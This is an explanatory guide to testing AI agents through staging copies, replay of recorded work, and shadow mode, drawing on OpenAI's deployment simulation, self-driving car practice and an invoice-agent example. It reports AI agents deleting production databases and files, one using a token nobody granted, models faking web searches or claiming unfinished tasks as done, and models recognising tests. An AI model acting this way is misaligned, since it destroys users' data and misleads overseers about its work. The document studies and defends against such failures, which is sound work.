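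On 28 July 2026, an agent mistook a production database for a disposable one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and asked it to repair the structure with a tool called Prisma. Older versions of Prisma plan such repairs in a scratch copy called a "shadow database" (unrelated to shadow mode), which they wipe at the start of every run. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the agent gave Prisma the production database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Prisma then rebuilt the tables empty, but left out two because it used an outdated set of instructions. The developer recovered most of the content.

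The agent could not have done this without a production password, whatever address it supplied. Prisma has also changed the tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version that needs no shadow database and marks each database with the version of its structure. A planned change runs only if the marker matches the version the change was written for. A good staging copy probably has the same marker as production, though, so this check cannot replace separate credentials.

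Links to live files can also connect a test environment to the live one. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment whose folders included links to live files. It treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. The account rests on the developer's own post, which has since been deleted. A test environment on a separate machine, with copies instead of links, would have contained the damage. The same precaution would have helped in the case that Tom's Hardware describes in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

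People noticed all these deletions quickly because something had visibly disappeared. A less visible effect of staging work on live systems could itself become a delayed error. If the invoice agent's staging copy were connected to the live ledger by mistake, forty practice invoices might go unnoticed among the real entries until the monthly close.

Before the agent's first run, the company can test the boundary by logging in with the agent's staging credentials and trying to make a harmless change in each live system. Every attempt should fail. The company should also search the agent's machine for other credentials, because the PocketOS agent used a token nobody had given it.

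### Replaying conversations before a release

Staging tests usually cover situations that someone thought to include. Replay draws its cases from real work, so it also covers situations that nobody thought of. OpenAI has described a large example, called Deployment Simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works in five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
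2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers settle on a list of behaviours to count, with a grader for each. A grader is a language model with written instructions for recognising one behaviour. The share of responses it flags becomes the forecast for the release.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

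Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For three of the releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

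For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts.

The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 responses would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. According to OpenAI, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

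The method did better at forecasting the direction of large changes. Among the behaviours that could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so for 7. But the simulation's estimates of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate for most of the others.

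Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not anticipate it. When Williams and colleagues later ran the automated audit on a simulation of that release, it detected the behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew existed.

Testing on recorded work can miss rare behaviours entirely. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. An office has far fewer records. If the company replays a month of 21,000 invoices and finds no duplicate payments, it can be 95% confident only that duplicates affect fewer than about one invoice in 7,000, so there could still be about three a month.

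### Simulation error and changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two effects after GPT-5.4's release. They first had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared those regenerated responses with the ones GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations. Both sets were simulated the same way, so the difference came from the conversations.

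The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating responses differed from the software that served real users. They have since fixed it.

Changes in use were a smaller problem between these releases, but they may be a bigger one for an agent that gains new tools. Once the invoice agent can schedule payments, clerks may start forwarding it urgent bills that they used to handle themselves, and a replay of last month's invoices would not include those bills.

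### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent needs responses from its tools. If the old version looked up order 4417 and the new one looks up order 4471, the recording has no result for the new lookup. Letting the new version use the real tools would solve this, but the agent could then cause the damage that the test should prevent.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took about 120,000 recorded jobs that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. They had the unreleased GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each job while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

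The simulator could read the original job, so it could give an identical call the same response. It could also run some commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and search a database of past tool calls and their responses. It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a third model, the discriminator, pairs of endings to the same job, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a further check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real use.

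These results come from jobs for which OpenAI had the complete code. The discriminator was also built on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect flaws it missed. The researchers add that the original recording helps less when the new model takes a very different path. An invoice agent's tools may be harder to imitate than a coding agent's, because a simulator can run code to get the result but has to predict how a supplier would answer an email.

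A company can replay its agent's work only if it has recorded that work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated Deployment Simulation with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agent work, such as lying about tools, than for the other behaviours.

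### Whether a model can tell replay from real use

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of items from conventional tests. The cues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions.

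They also searched the model's written thoughts for reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader might score an answer. This reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it appeared in 62% and 76%.

These comparisons used ordinary chats, so they don't show that an agent would mistake a staging environment for a live one. A supplier called Test Company 1 with a bill for exactly £100 would make it obvious that the invoice agent was being tested. Copied records and realistic tool responses give fewer clues.

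### Finding delayed errors in old work

Deployment Simulation regenerates and grades only one response, so it can catch errors that a grader recognises immediately. For example, a grader that knows the company's accounting rules can flag laptops booked to the repairs account without waiting for the monthly close. But if the agent accepts a delivery date that the warehouse cannot meet, the response may look fine, and the replay ends before the delivery takes place.

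Using old recordings can make up for part of this. By December, the company knows which of June's invoices caused trouble, because accountants have moved the misplaced entries, suppliers have complained about missing payments, and perhaps an audit has turned up duplicates. If the company replays June's invoices through a new version of the agent, it can compare each choice with the corrected records without waiting for errors to surface.

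For this to work, the agent must see the records as they stood in June, because it could copy the right answer from the corrected ledger. The corrections must also be genuine, which is why GitHub's rule about recording their origin matters.

Recordings old enough to reveal slow errors may not represent current work well. Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent conversations give the best forecasts, because people's use of a model changes from week to week. But last week's invoices have not yet been through a monthly close, so errors that the close would reveal may still be undetected. The company can replay a recent set of recordings to see how the agent handles today's mix of work, and a set older than most of its detection delays to look for slow errors.

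Old records also show only the results of what someone did at the time. If a clerk turned down a delivery date in June and the new agent accepts it, nobody knows whether the warehouse staff would have found room.

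## Shadow mode in self-driving car development

Car developers have used shadow mode for about a decade, and their experience shows both what it can reveal and where it misleads.

In shadow mode, the driving software runs on the car's onboard computer while a person drives. It receives the same live camera and sensor data it would use to drive the car, and continuously computes how it would steer, accelerate or brake. It has no connection to the actuators, the parts that turn the wheels and press the brakes, so its mistakes cannot cause a crash and nobody has to be ready to correct them. Its decisions go only to a log, which the developer can compare with what the driver did.

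### What Tesla announced and what it published

Tesla drew wide attention to the practice in October 2016, when it announced that all its new cars would carry self-driving hardware. Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that the system would first run in shadow mode and record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to show regulators statistically significant data from these records. He said that with this evidence, Tesla could let the system act.

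According to Ubergizmo (2016), the data would show the software's false positives and false negatives. A false positive is an unnecessary action, such as braking for a plastic bag. A false negative is a failure to act when action was needed. Counting either requires knowing the right action, and the driver's behaviour is only a rough guide to that. If the driver brakes hard and the software would have carried on, the software may have missed a hazard, or the driver may have braked late for an exit. Crashes are more informative because, for example, if a driver hits a stopped lorry and the software would have braked two seconds earlier, the software would probably have done better. But crashes are rare, so most of the log consists of disagreements where no crash followed.

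Tesla gave more detail in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates self-driving tests in the state. The letter covered the year to 1 December 2017, and Automotive Testing Technology International quoted it at length. Tesla wrote that features ran in the background of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". It compared these features with its existing driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and with how people drove. Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. It argued that billions of miles of data from customers' cars let it develop the system more efficiently than a limited number of test vehicles would.

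Musk's announcement, as the press reported it, and the quoted letter describe a method but give no count of false positives, false negatives or accidents avoided. The billions of miles refer to driving from which Tesla received data. Tesla may have compared the software's decisions with the driver's over far fewer miles.

The figures Tesla did offer in support of a feature came from software that was already steering. In April 2019 it cited 66 million miles and more than 9 million lane changes with Navigate on Autopilot, which guides a car along motorways. The Los Angeles Times column *Tesla's new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers* objected that 66 million miles proved nothing about safety, since American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. The lane-change count also leaves out any bad suggestions that drivers refused, because the standard system suggested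 a change and waited for the driver to confirm it.

Consumer Reports tested a new option that changed lanes without waiting for the driver to confirm. It found that the cars cut off other vehicles and had trouble detecting fast traffic approaching from behind. Earlier lane changes, which drivers had approved, were weak evidence of how well the cars would change lanes without approval.

Two cases involving Tesla's public claims about its technology are further reasons to want published results. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reported on a DMV memo about a meeting with a Tesla engineer. The California DMV later concluded in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that the company had broken state law in how it advertised its driver assistance. Neither case concerned shadow mode, so they don't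 show that its results were poor.

Vice reasonably welcomed Tesla's 2016 plan because human drivers would test and improve the software before Tesla deployed it. Electrek, commenting on a later letter to the DMV, was "on the fence" about whether customers who had paid for full self-driving should worry, but called shadow mode on hundreds of thousands of cars a great advantage. A fleet of that size will encounter situations that a small test team would never think of, which helps the developer even if outsiders never see the results.

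### When the software would have braked and the driver did not

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 60 metres ahead. The software would brake gently, at 4 m/s². The driver thinks the pedestrian is waiting and keeps the same speed.

| Time after the decision | Distance the real car has travelled | Distance the braking car would have travelled | Gap |
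|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | 18 m | 2 m |
| 2 seconds | 40 m | 32 m | 8 m |
| 3 seconds | 60 m, level with the pedestrian | 42 m | 18 m |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 50 m, stopped | 50 m |

If the software would brake at 4 m/s² but the driver keeps a steady speed, the distance between the real car and where the software would have put it is ½ × 4 × t² metres after t seconds, until the braking car would have stopped. This is an example of divergence, the growing difference between the recorded world and the one the software's choices would have produced. From the moment the driver doesn't brake, the sensors record only what follows from the driver's choice.

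The software's next decisions therefore respond to a situation it would have avoided. After one second, the sensors show the car still travelling at 20 metres per second and now only 40 metres from the pedestrian, as though the brakes had failed. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a deceleration of v²/2d. This was 3.3 m/s² at the start, is 5 m/s² after one second, and reaches 10 m/s² after two, about the most that good tyres can manage on a dry road. The situation in the log looks like an emergency, although the software's first gentle braking would have stopped the car 10 metres short of the pedestrian.

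The outcome is ambiguous too. The pedestrian stays on the kerb and the driver passes safely, so a simple comparison counts the software's decision to brake as a false positive. But the pedestrian may have stayed there only because the car didn't slow down.

If the braking was unnecessary, the danger would be a collision from behind. In 2022, a Tesla under automated control braked unexpectedly, which led to an eight-car pile-up. In shadow mode, the car would not have braked, and the software's decision would only have been logged as a disagreement with the driver.

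### A virtual car that restarts from the real one

Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have tried to limit divergence with a method called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. In *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), Wachenfeld discussed it as a way to collect safety data. Cheng Wang developed and implemented it in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021).

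A person or an automated system drives the real car, while the software under test drives a virtual car in a virtual copy of the surroundings, built from the real car's sensor data. The virtual car has its own position and speed. In the braking example, after one second it is 2 metres behind the real car and 4 metres per second slower, so the software makes its next decision as if the car had braked.

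The sensors are still on the real car, however, and measure everything from there. After two seconds, they place the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The virtual car is 8 metres further back, so the pedestrian should be 28 metres ahead of it. Wang makes this correction with a coordinate transformation. In its general form, if the sensors place an object at position p, and the virtual car is displaced from the real one by d and turned by an angle θ, the object's position relative to the virtual car is

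p′ = R(−θ)(p − d),

where R(−θ) rotates the result to match the direction the virtual car is facing. Here the two cars face the same way and d is −8 metres, so p′ = 20 − (−8) = 28.

The transformation can move objects but can't add any that the sensors missed, such as a cyclist whom a parked van hides from the real car but not from the virtual one. It also can't change how other people drive. Suppose the virtual car brakes but the real one doesn't, and another car is following the real one at the same speed, 30 metres behind. The following car has no reason to brake, so it hits the virtual car after just under four seconds. The log would contain a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

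Wang therefore gives each virtual car a limited lifetime. When it ends, the software starts a new one at the real car's current position and speed. A second setting, the birth cycle, controls how often new virtual cars start. With a lifetime of three seconds, the braking example would end with a gap of 18 metres, before the false collision.

The virtual car's lifetime also limits which mistakes the method can reveal. If the software chooses a lane that will force a dangerous merge 20 seconds later, a virtual car that lasts three seconds will never reach the merge. The lifetime has to be long enough for the mistake to show but short enough for the virtual surroundings to stay believable. A few seconds may be suitable for a braking decision, but there may be no suitable lifetime for a mistake that takes weeks to show.

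A car produces too much data to keep, so Wang defines triggers, conditions that identify the scenes worth examining. The triggers rely on a criticality index, a measure of how dangerous a situation is. A simple index would be the braking needed to avoid a collision, v²/2d. Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes an acceleration-based measure that considers several ways of evading a collision. Existing measures often cover only braking and accelerating, or work only after the drive.

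A trigger fires only after the decision that led to the danger. Wang's design therefore includes a ring buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. The system can copy out the last few seconds of data before they disappear, so engineers can see how the situation developed.

In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) applied the method to two simulated cases and one real case, and found that the triggers could identify critical situations. These three cases show that the method can work, but they don't show how many dangerous decisions it would miss in a large fleet.

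Some parts of the software can run in shadow mode with much less trouble from divergence. Wang's project also tested a program that detects lane markings. The markings are in the same place whether or not the software would have braked, so engineers can compare the program's output with the road without working out what would have happened next.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Engineers call a test closed-loop if the software's decisions affect what it receives next, and open-loop if they don't. Ordinary shadow mode is open-loop, as was OpenAI's replay of old chats, which regenerated only a single response. A staging environment is closed-loop, because an agent that writes to the copied ledger will find its own entry there later.

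Open-loop tests take fewer resources than closed-loop tests, but they can be misleading about planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that a planner with a better open-loop score could do worse in closed-loop tests. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its open-loop test, the planner predicts where the human driver will go over the next eight seconds. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives for 15 seconds, while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react. All scores run from 0 to 100.

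| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Learned planner that ignores other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Combination of improved rules and learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human driver | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scene, the rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human driver. This lowered its open-loop score, although it stayed on the road. The learned planner predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it had to drive, it made small errors, based its next predictions on them, and eventually left the road.

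The last row of the table shows that a replay of the human's driving, which agrees perfectly with the human, scored only 80 when the other cars reacted. The recorded movements suited that day's traffic, and a replay can't adjust when another car does something different.

The comparison may have favoured the simple rules. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the reacting cars in the simulator follow similar rules. This can't fully explain the result, because the rule-based planner did almost as well with recorded traffic. The combined planner scored well on both kinds of test by using the rules for the first two seconds of each plan and the learned part only to correct what came later.

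Driving software and its open-loop tests have both changed a great deal since 2023. Newer tests check whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make progress, as well as how far it is from the human driver's path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from one such test, NAVSIM, with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short simulated routes. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the methods in the same order. They found no significant correlation for the older measure, distance from the human's path.

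This is encouraging, but only eight methods had complete results on both tests, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The two tests ranked 3 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite orders. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the same model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs.

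Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that small deviations compound. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2% of its progress score over NAVSIM's four seconds. Over a whole route, it may miss a green light, wait for the next one, fall further behind and run out of time. They did not test this explanation.

In an open-loop test, other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. If the planner cuts in front of one, the manoeuvre may look safe, even though in real traffic the other driver might have to brake or swerve. Consumer Reports found a similar fault in Tesla's lane changes, and ordinary shadow mode could miss it for the same reason.

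They also cite work from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which found a regular mathematical relationship between open-loop errors and closed-loop failures within one family of designs. The relationship did not hold between different designs. Shadow results may therefore be a better guide for comparing two similar versions of a system than for deciding whether to replace it with a different kind.

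### From a few cars to several cities

A developer eventually has to let the software drive to find out how other road users respond to it. Wachenfeld proposed a strategy for doing this before anyone can prove the software is safe. It limits how much the cars drive and adjusts the limit as new data arrive.

Suppose the data so far rule out anything worse than one serious crash per million kilometres, and society accepts at most two such crashes a year from the new technology. The fleet may then drive up to two million kilometres that year. If it drives that far without a serious crash, the evidence against a worse rate is stronger, and the limit can rise. The limit depends on the worst crash rate still consistent with the data, not on how safe the developer believes the software is.

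Tesla gradually expanded access to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which can steer but requires driver supervision. In March 2021, according to the International Business Times, Musk wrote that about 2,000 owners had it and that Tesla had withdrawn it from drivers who paid too little attention. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) recounts that after Tesla released version 10.3 to customers in October 2021, the cars repeatedly gave forward collision warnings. Tesla temporarily went back to the previous version. Musk said that internal testing couldn't cover every hardware configuration in every condition.

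The fault became obvious within a day or so because each false warning alerted a driver, who could report it. A version that chose slightly worse lanes would have alerted nobody, and Tesla might have released it to the next group of owners.

Developers have also removed human supervision from robotaxis in steps. Waymo usually lets its own employees ride before the public. Employees were riding on motorways without a driver in 2024, and Waymo opened these trips to the public in November 2025. Tesla began its service in June 2025 in part of Austin, Texas, with invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Fortune reported that the plan also included a remote support team for cars that got stuck.

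The service had covered more than 7,000 miles in Austin by Tesla's earnings call in July 2025, according to *Earnings call transcript*. In October, the company narrowed its expansion plan from covering half the US population to covering 8 to 10 cities, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's conference call will disappoint the market* (2025). In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles of unsupervised driving in six cities without major accidents, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). That distance can reveal frequent faults but is far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes.

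Divergence also affects the supervised stages. When a safety driver takes over, the record shows what the person did next, so engineers can't tell from it whether the software would have coped. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a testing platform that lets the software continue driving after a takeover, in simulated traffic that starts from the real situation. This helps engineers identify unnecessary takeovers, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

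### What carries over to office and software agents

The same basic arrangement can be used for the invoice agent. One difference is that a car's cameras record the road regardless of what the software decides, while an agent chooses what to look up, and some lookups disclose information.

Restarting from the real world also works well for short, separate jobs. The invoice agent can begin each invoice with the real ledger, just as a new virtual car begins at the real car's position. How the agent books one delivery of laptops rarely affects the next invoice, so the gap stays small. An exception is when the agent would have paid a bill today but the clerk leaves it until Friday. The agent will find the bill unpaid tomorrow and may try to pay it again.

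Correspondence diverges much faster than driving. If the agent would have refused a delivery date that the clerk accepted, the supplier's next email responds to the clerk's acceptance, and from then on the agent is reading a conversation it would not have had.

A company can test how a coding agent handles the consequences of its own edits by copying the code, letting the agent change the copy and running the result. This is harder with a car, because nobody can copy a busy junction together with its drivers. A copy of the code is less useful when the outcome depends on people, for example on whether customers will understand a new payment page.

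The criticality index has no close equivalent in an office. Software can predict a collision seconds ahead from speeds and distances, but no similar formula shows that an entry belongs in another account. The company can use other triggers, such as a large payment or a disagreement between the agent and the clerk, but these miss a small mistake that both make.

A ring buffer for an office agent would also have to cover a much longer period. A few seconds of data can explain a near miss on the road, because the buffer still holds the decision that caused it. If an audit finds a duplicate payment eleven months later, the company needs the emails, the order records and the agent's proposed entry as they stood on the day of the decision. It therefore has to keep them at least until the audit is over.

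## Running an agent in shadow mode beside live work

Staging and replay test the invoice agent on work that someone has copied, recorded or made up. Shadow mode adds today's invoices, which a clerk still books. The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy each live input to the agent.
2. Let the agent read the records it needs.
3. Intercept every call that would change anything outside the run.
4. Return a plausible result, so that the agent carries on.
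5. Record what the agent intends to do at the moment it decides.
6. Compare the record with what the clerk did and, later, with what happened.

### Copying, reading and intercepting

Adaptive, which makes accounting software for builders, copies the inputs as they arrive. An email service delivers the same message to Adaptive's live and shadow systems, so any difference in the results can't come from the input (Radzewicz, 2025, *No Blind Spots*).

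Reading needs more care because of the timing. If the clerk books an invoice at 10:00 and the agent checks the ledger at 10:05, the agent finds the answer already there or takes the invoice for a duplicate. Adaptive replaces its shadow database with a copy of the live one at 03:00 every night, so the copy contains none of that day's entries, but it also lacks any orders placed since then. Radzewicz accepts the lag because Adaptive is measuring accuracy, not simulating urgent writes. A company whose orders and invoices often arrive on the same day could instead let the agent read the live records and hide only the entry for the invoice it is processing.

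The program that intercepts calls should allow only those on a list of harmless reads, so that it also blocks calls to tools nobody has classified yet. The list should exclude web searches that could disclose private data and reads that change what other people see. For example, opening a message in a shared mailbox may mark it as read and lead the clerk to skip it. Credentials without write permission provide a second barrier. Adaptive's shadow agents cannot send notifications or write to outside services such as the bookkeeping program QuickBooks.

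When the agent tries to write to the ledger, the program might return a message that entry 20531 has been saved. If the agent then rereads the ledger and doesn't find that entry, it may conclude that the write failed and try again. The program therefore has to keep the agent's pending entries and add them to whatever the agent reads. Where no simple rule can produce a believable result, a second model can simulate the result, as in OpenAI's replay of coding jobs.

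The record of each decision should contain the full tool call, everything the agent had read by then, the agent's version and the time. It also has to outlast the shadow environment. Adaptive wipes its shadow database every night, so it copies the results to a separate data store every hour.

The clerk should not see the agent's proposal before booking the invoice. A clerk who sees "repairs account" on the screen may accept it without thinking, and the log would then record a shared mistake as agreement.

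### After the first withheld write

Suppose the agent books an invoice to a supplier that the company blocked last week. The real ledger would reject the entry, and the agent would have to find out why. In the shadow run the entry appears to succeed, so the agent schedules a payment and drafts a reply promising the money by Friday. After the first withheld write, the agent is working from an invented state, so it may make mistakes that it would never have made in real work, or avoid ones that it would have made.

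The company could stop each run at the first withheld write. The log would then be based entirely on real records, but it would not cover payments or replies. Alternatively, the company could wait until the clerk has booked the invoice, give the agent the clerk's entry as if it were the agent's own, and ask for the next step. Each decision would then start from the real state, which limits how far the agent's run diverges from the live work.

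Restarting measures each step's error rate without the effect of earlier mistakes. If each of the five invoice steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 10% of invoices would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^5). But a restarted run can't show what the agent does after its own mistake, because the clerk's entry has replaced it. The agent might notice and correct the mistake, or might build on it, like the coding agent that started its website in the wrong folder.

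A mix of the two probably suits most office work. The run can continue past a write whose result is predictable, such as a saved entry with a reference number, and stop where the next step depends on someone's answer. The invoice agent could go through the ledger entry, the payment and the reply in one run, then stop and restart from the real correspondence when the supplier's next email arrives. Labeling every logged step with the number of withheld writes before it helps. If the error rate jumps after the first withheld write, the invented results may be the cause.

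Many agents already have natural stopping places. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. The share may be lower now that agents handle longer jobs.

### Scientist and code that only reads

Programmers have compared old and new code on live requests for years, and much of their experience applies to agents. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduced a library for this, which GitHub used when rewriting the code that decides who may see and change each repository. When a request arrives, Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, compares their results and running times, and records any difference. The user always gets the old code's result, even if the new code crashes, and Scientist records the crash.

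GitHub used live requests because bugs in old systems leave faulty records behind over the years, and users come to rely on how the system handles those records.

The library is not meant for code with side effects, and GitHub used it only for reads. If the new code writes to the same database as the old, or clears a shared cache, it changes the behaviour it is supposed to be compared with. In a conference talk, Netflix engineer Fernandez-Ivern described comparison systems that control for some side effects and for services that respond differently when called twice. For example, if a service assigns the next free order number, the old and new code will get different numbers, and the comparison has to allow for that.

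Choosing an account for the laptops is close to what Scientist was built for, since the agent reads records and produces an answer. Writing the entry is different because it changes the ledger. The company can intercept the write and compare it like any other answer, but the interception has to work every time. If one write gets through, the real ledger will contain the invoice twice, which is a delayed error caused by the test.

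### Comparing the old version with itself

When a company replaces one version of its agent with another, it can run the new one in shadow mode beside the old one. Some of their answers will differ by chance. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a way to measure how many. Diffy sends each request to three running programs, one with the new code and two with the same old code.

The two old copies' responses should match, but they can differ if they contain the current time, a random number or live data that changed in between. Diffy measures how often the old copies' responses differ from each other, and how often the new code's responses differ from those of one old copy. If the two rates are about the same, it treats the new code's differences as noise.

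Agents vary more than most web services do, and Huo and colleagues point out that several different answers to the same request may all be acceptable. So suppose the company runs the old invoice agent twice on each invoice and finds that it disagrees with itself on 6% of them, while the new version disagrees with the old on 8%. After 500 invoices, that means 30 disagreements against 40. Treating the two comparisons as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

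√((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 500) ≈ 0.016,

so the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1 to +5 percentage points. It takes about 1,250 invoices before a gap of 2 points exceeds its own margin of error. An office with 1,000 invoices a day has that many within two days, but a team whose agent handles ten contracts a week would wait more than two years.

The overall rate can also hide important differences. Diffy counts each type of difference separately, and the company can do the same for each field of an entry. For example, the old version might disagree with itself only about the wording of a note, while the new version differs from the old in the wording on 6% of invoices and in the account on another 2%. Disagreements about the account would then have risen from none to 10 in 500 invoices, which is unlikely to be chance. Someone still has to check which version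 chose the right account on those 10 invoices.

Keegan Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, made such a comparison for an agent that helps home-care agencies fill shifts. When an agency asks who is free, the agent decides whether to include each caregiver. Wang trained a smaller, cheaper model on 11,621 of the agent's recorded decisions, then tested it by replaying 880 others, not in a live shadow run. The new model matched the records in 91.3% of cases. When Wang reran the old model on 150 of its own recorded cases, it matched its earlier decisions in only 72.7%. A rule requiring 95% agreement with the records would have rejected both models, the old one by a much wider margin.

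Chance alone probably didn't produce that gap. If a model gives its more common answer with probability q, two of its runs agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.727 when q is about 0.84. No new model could match the records much more than 84% of the time, or 88% allowing for the small sample. The new model exceeded this, so the rerun must have differed from the records for some reason besides chance. One possible reason is that Wang had removed recorded rejections that lacked a strong justification. The doubtful cases left in the records would then be mainly ones the old model happened to approve, and it often rejected these on a second run.

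### The clerk's entry, an expert's review and the outcome

The company can check whether the agent was right by comparing its decision with the clerk's, with an expert's later review of the case, or with what eventually happened.

| Yardstick | When it is available | If agent and clerk both book the laptops to repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's entry | Same day | Hidden, because they agree | Treats the clerk's habits and mistakes as correct |
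| Expert review | Days | Found, if the expert also checks cases where they agree | Takes time, and the expert sees only what the records contain |
| Outcome | At the monthly close, at the audit or never | Found, if the close or the audit catches it | Results from what the clerk did |

The clerk's entry takes no extra work to collect, so it is the natural first thing to compare the agent's output with. But a disagreement with the clerk is not always an error. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, examined 9,370 suggestions from a customer support agent that its human operators had rejected. They estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from operators' preferences or from optional steps. The operators accepted 87% of the agent's proposed clicks on controls but only 51% of its messages to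 customers, where tone and wording are partly a matter of taste. The agent was a copilot, so an operator saw each important suggestion and approved or corrected it. In shadow mode the clerk doesn't see the agent's output, so the log won't contain even a rejection to help explain a disagreement.

Agreement between the models also doesn't prove that a decision was correct, as Wang's results show. A professional scheduler judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. These were all 77 cases on which the models disagreed and a sample of 115 from the 803 on which they agreed. Where the models disagreed, the scheduler preferred the new model's decision in 48 cases and the old model's in 29.

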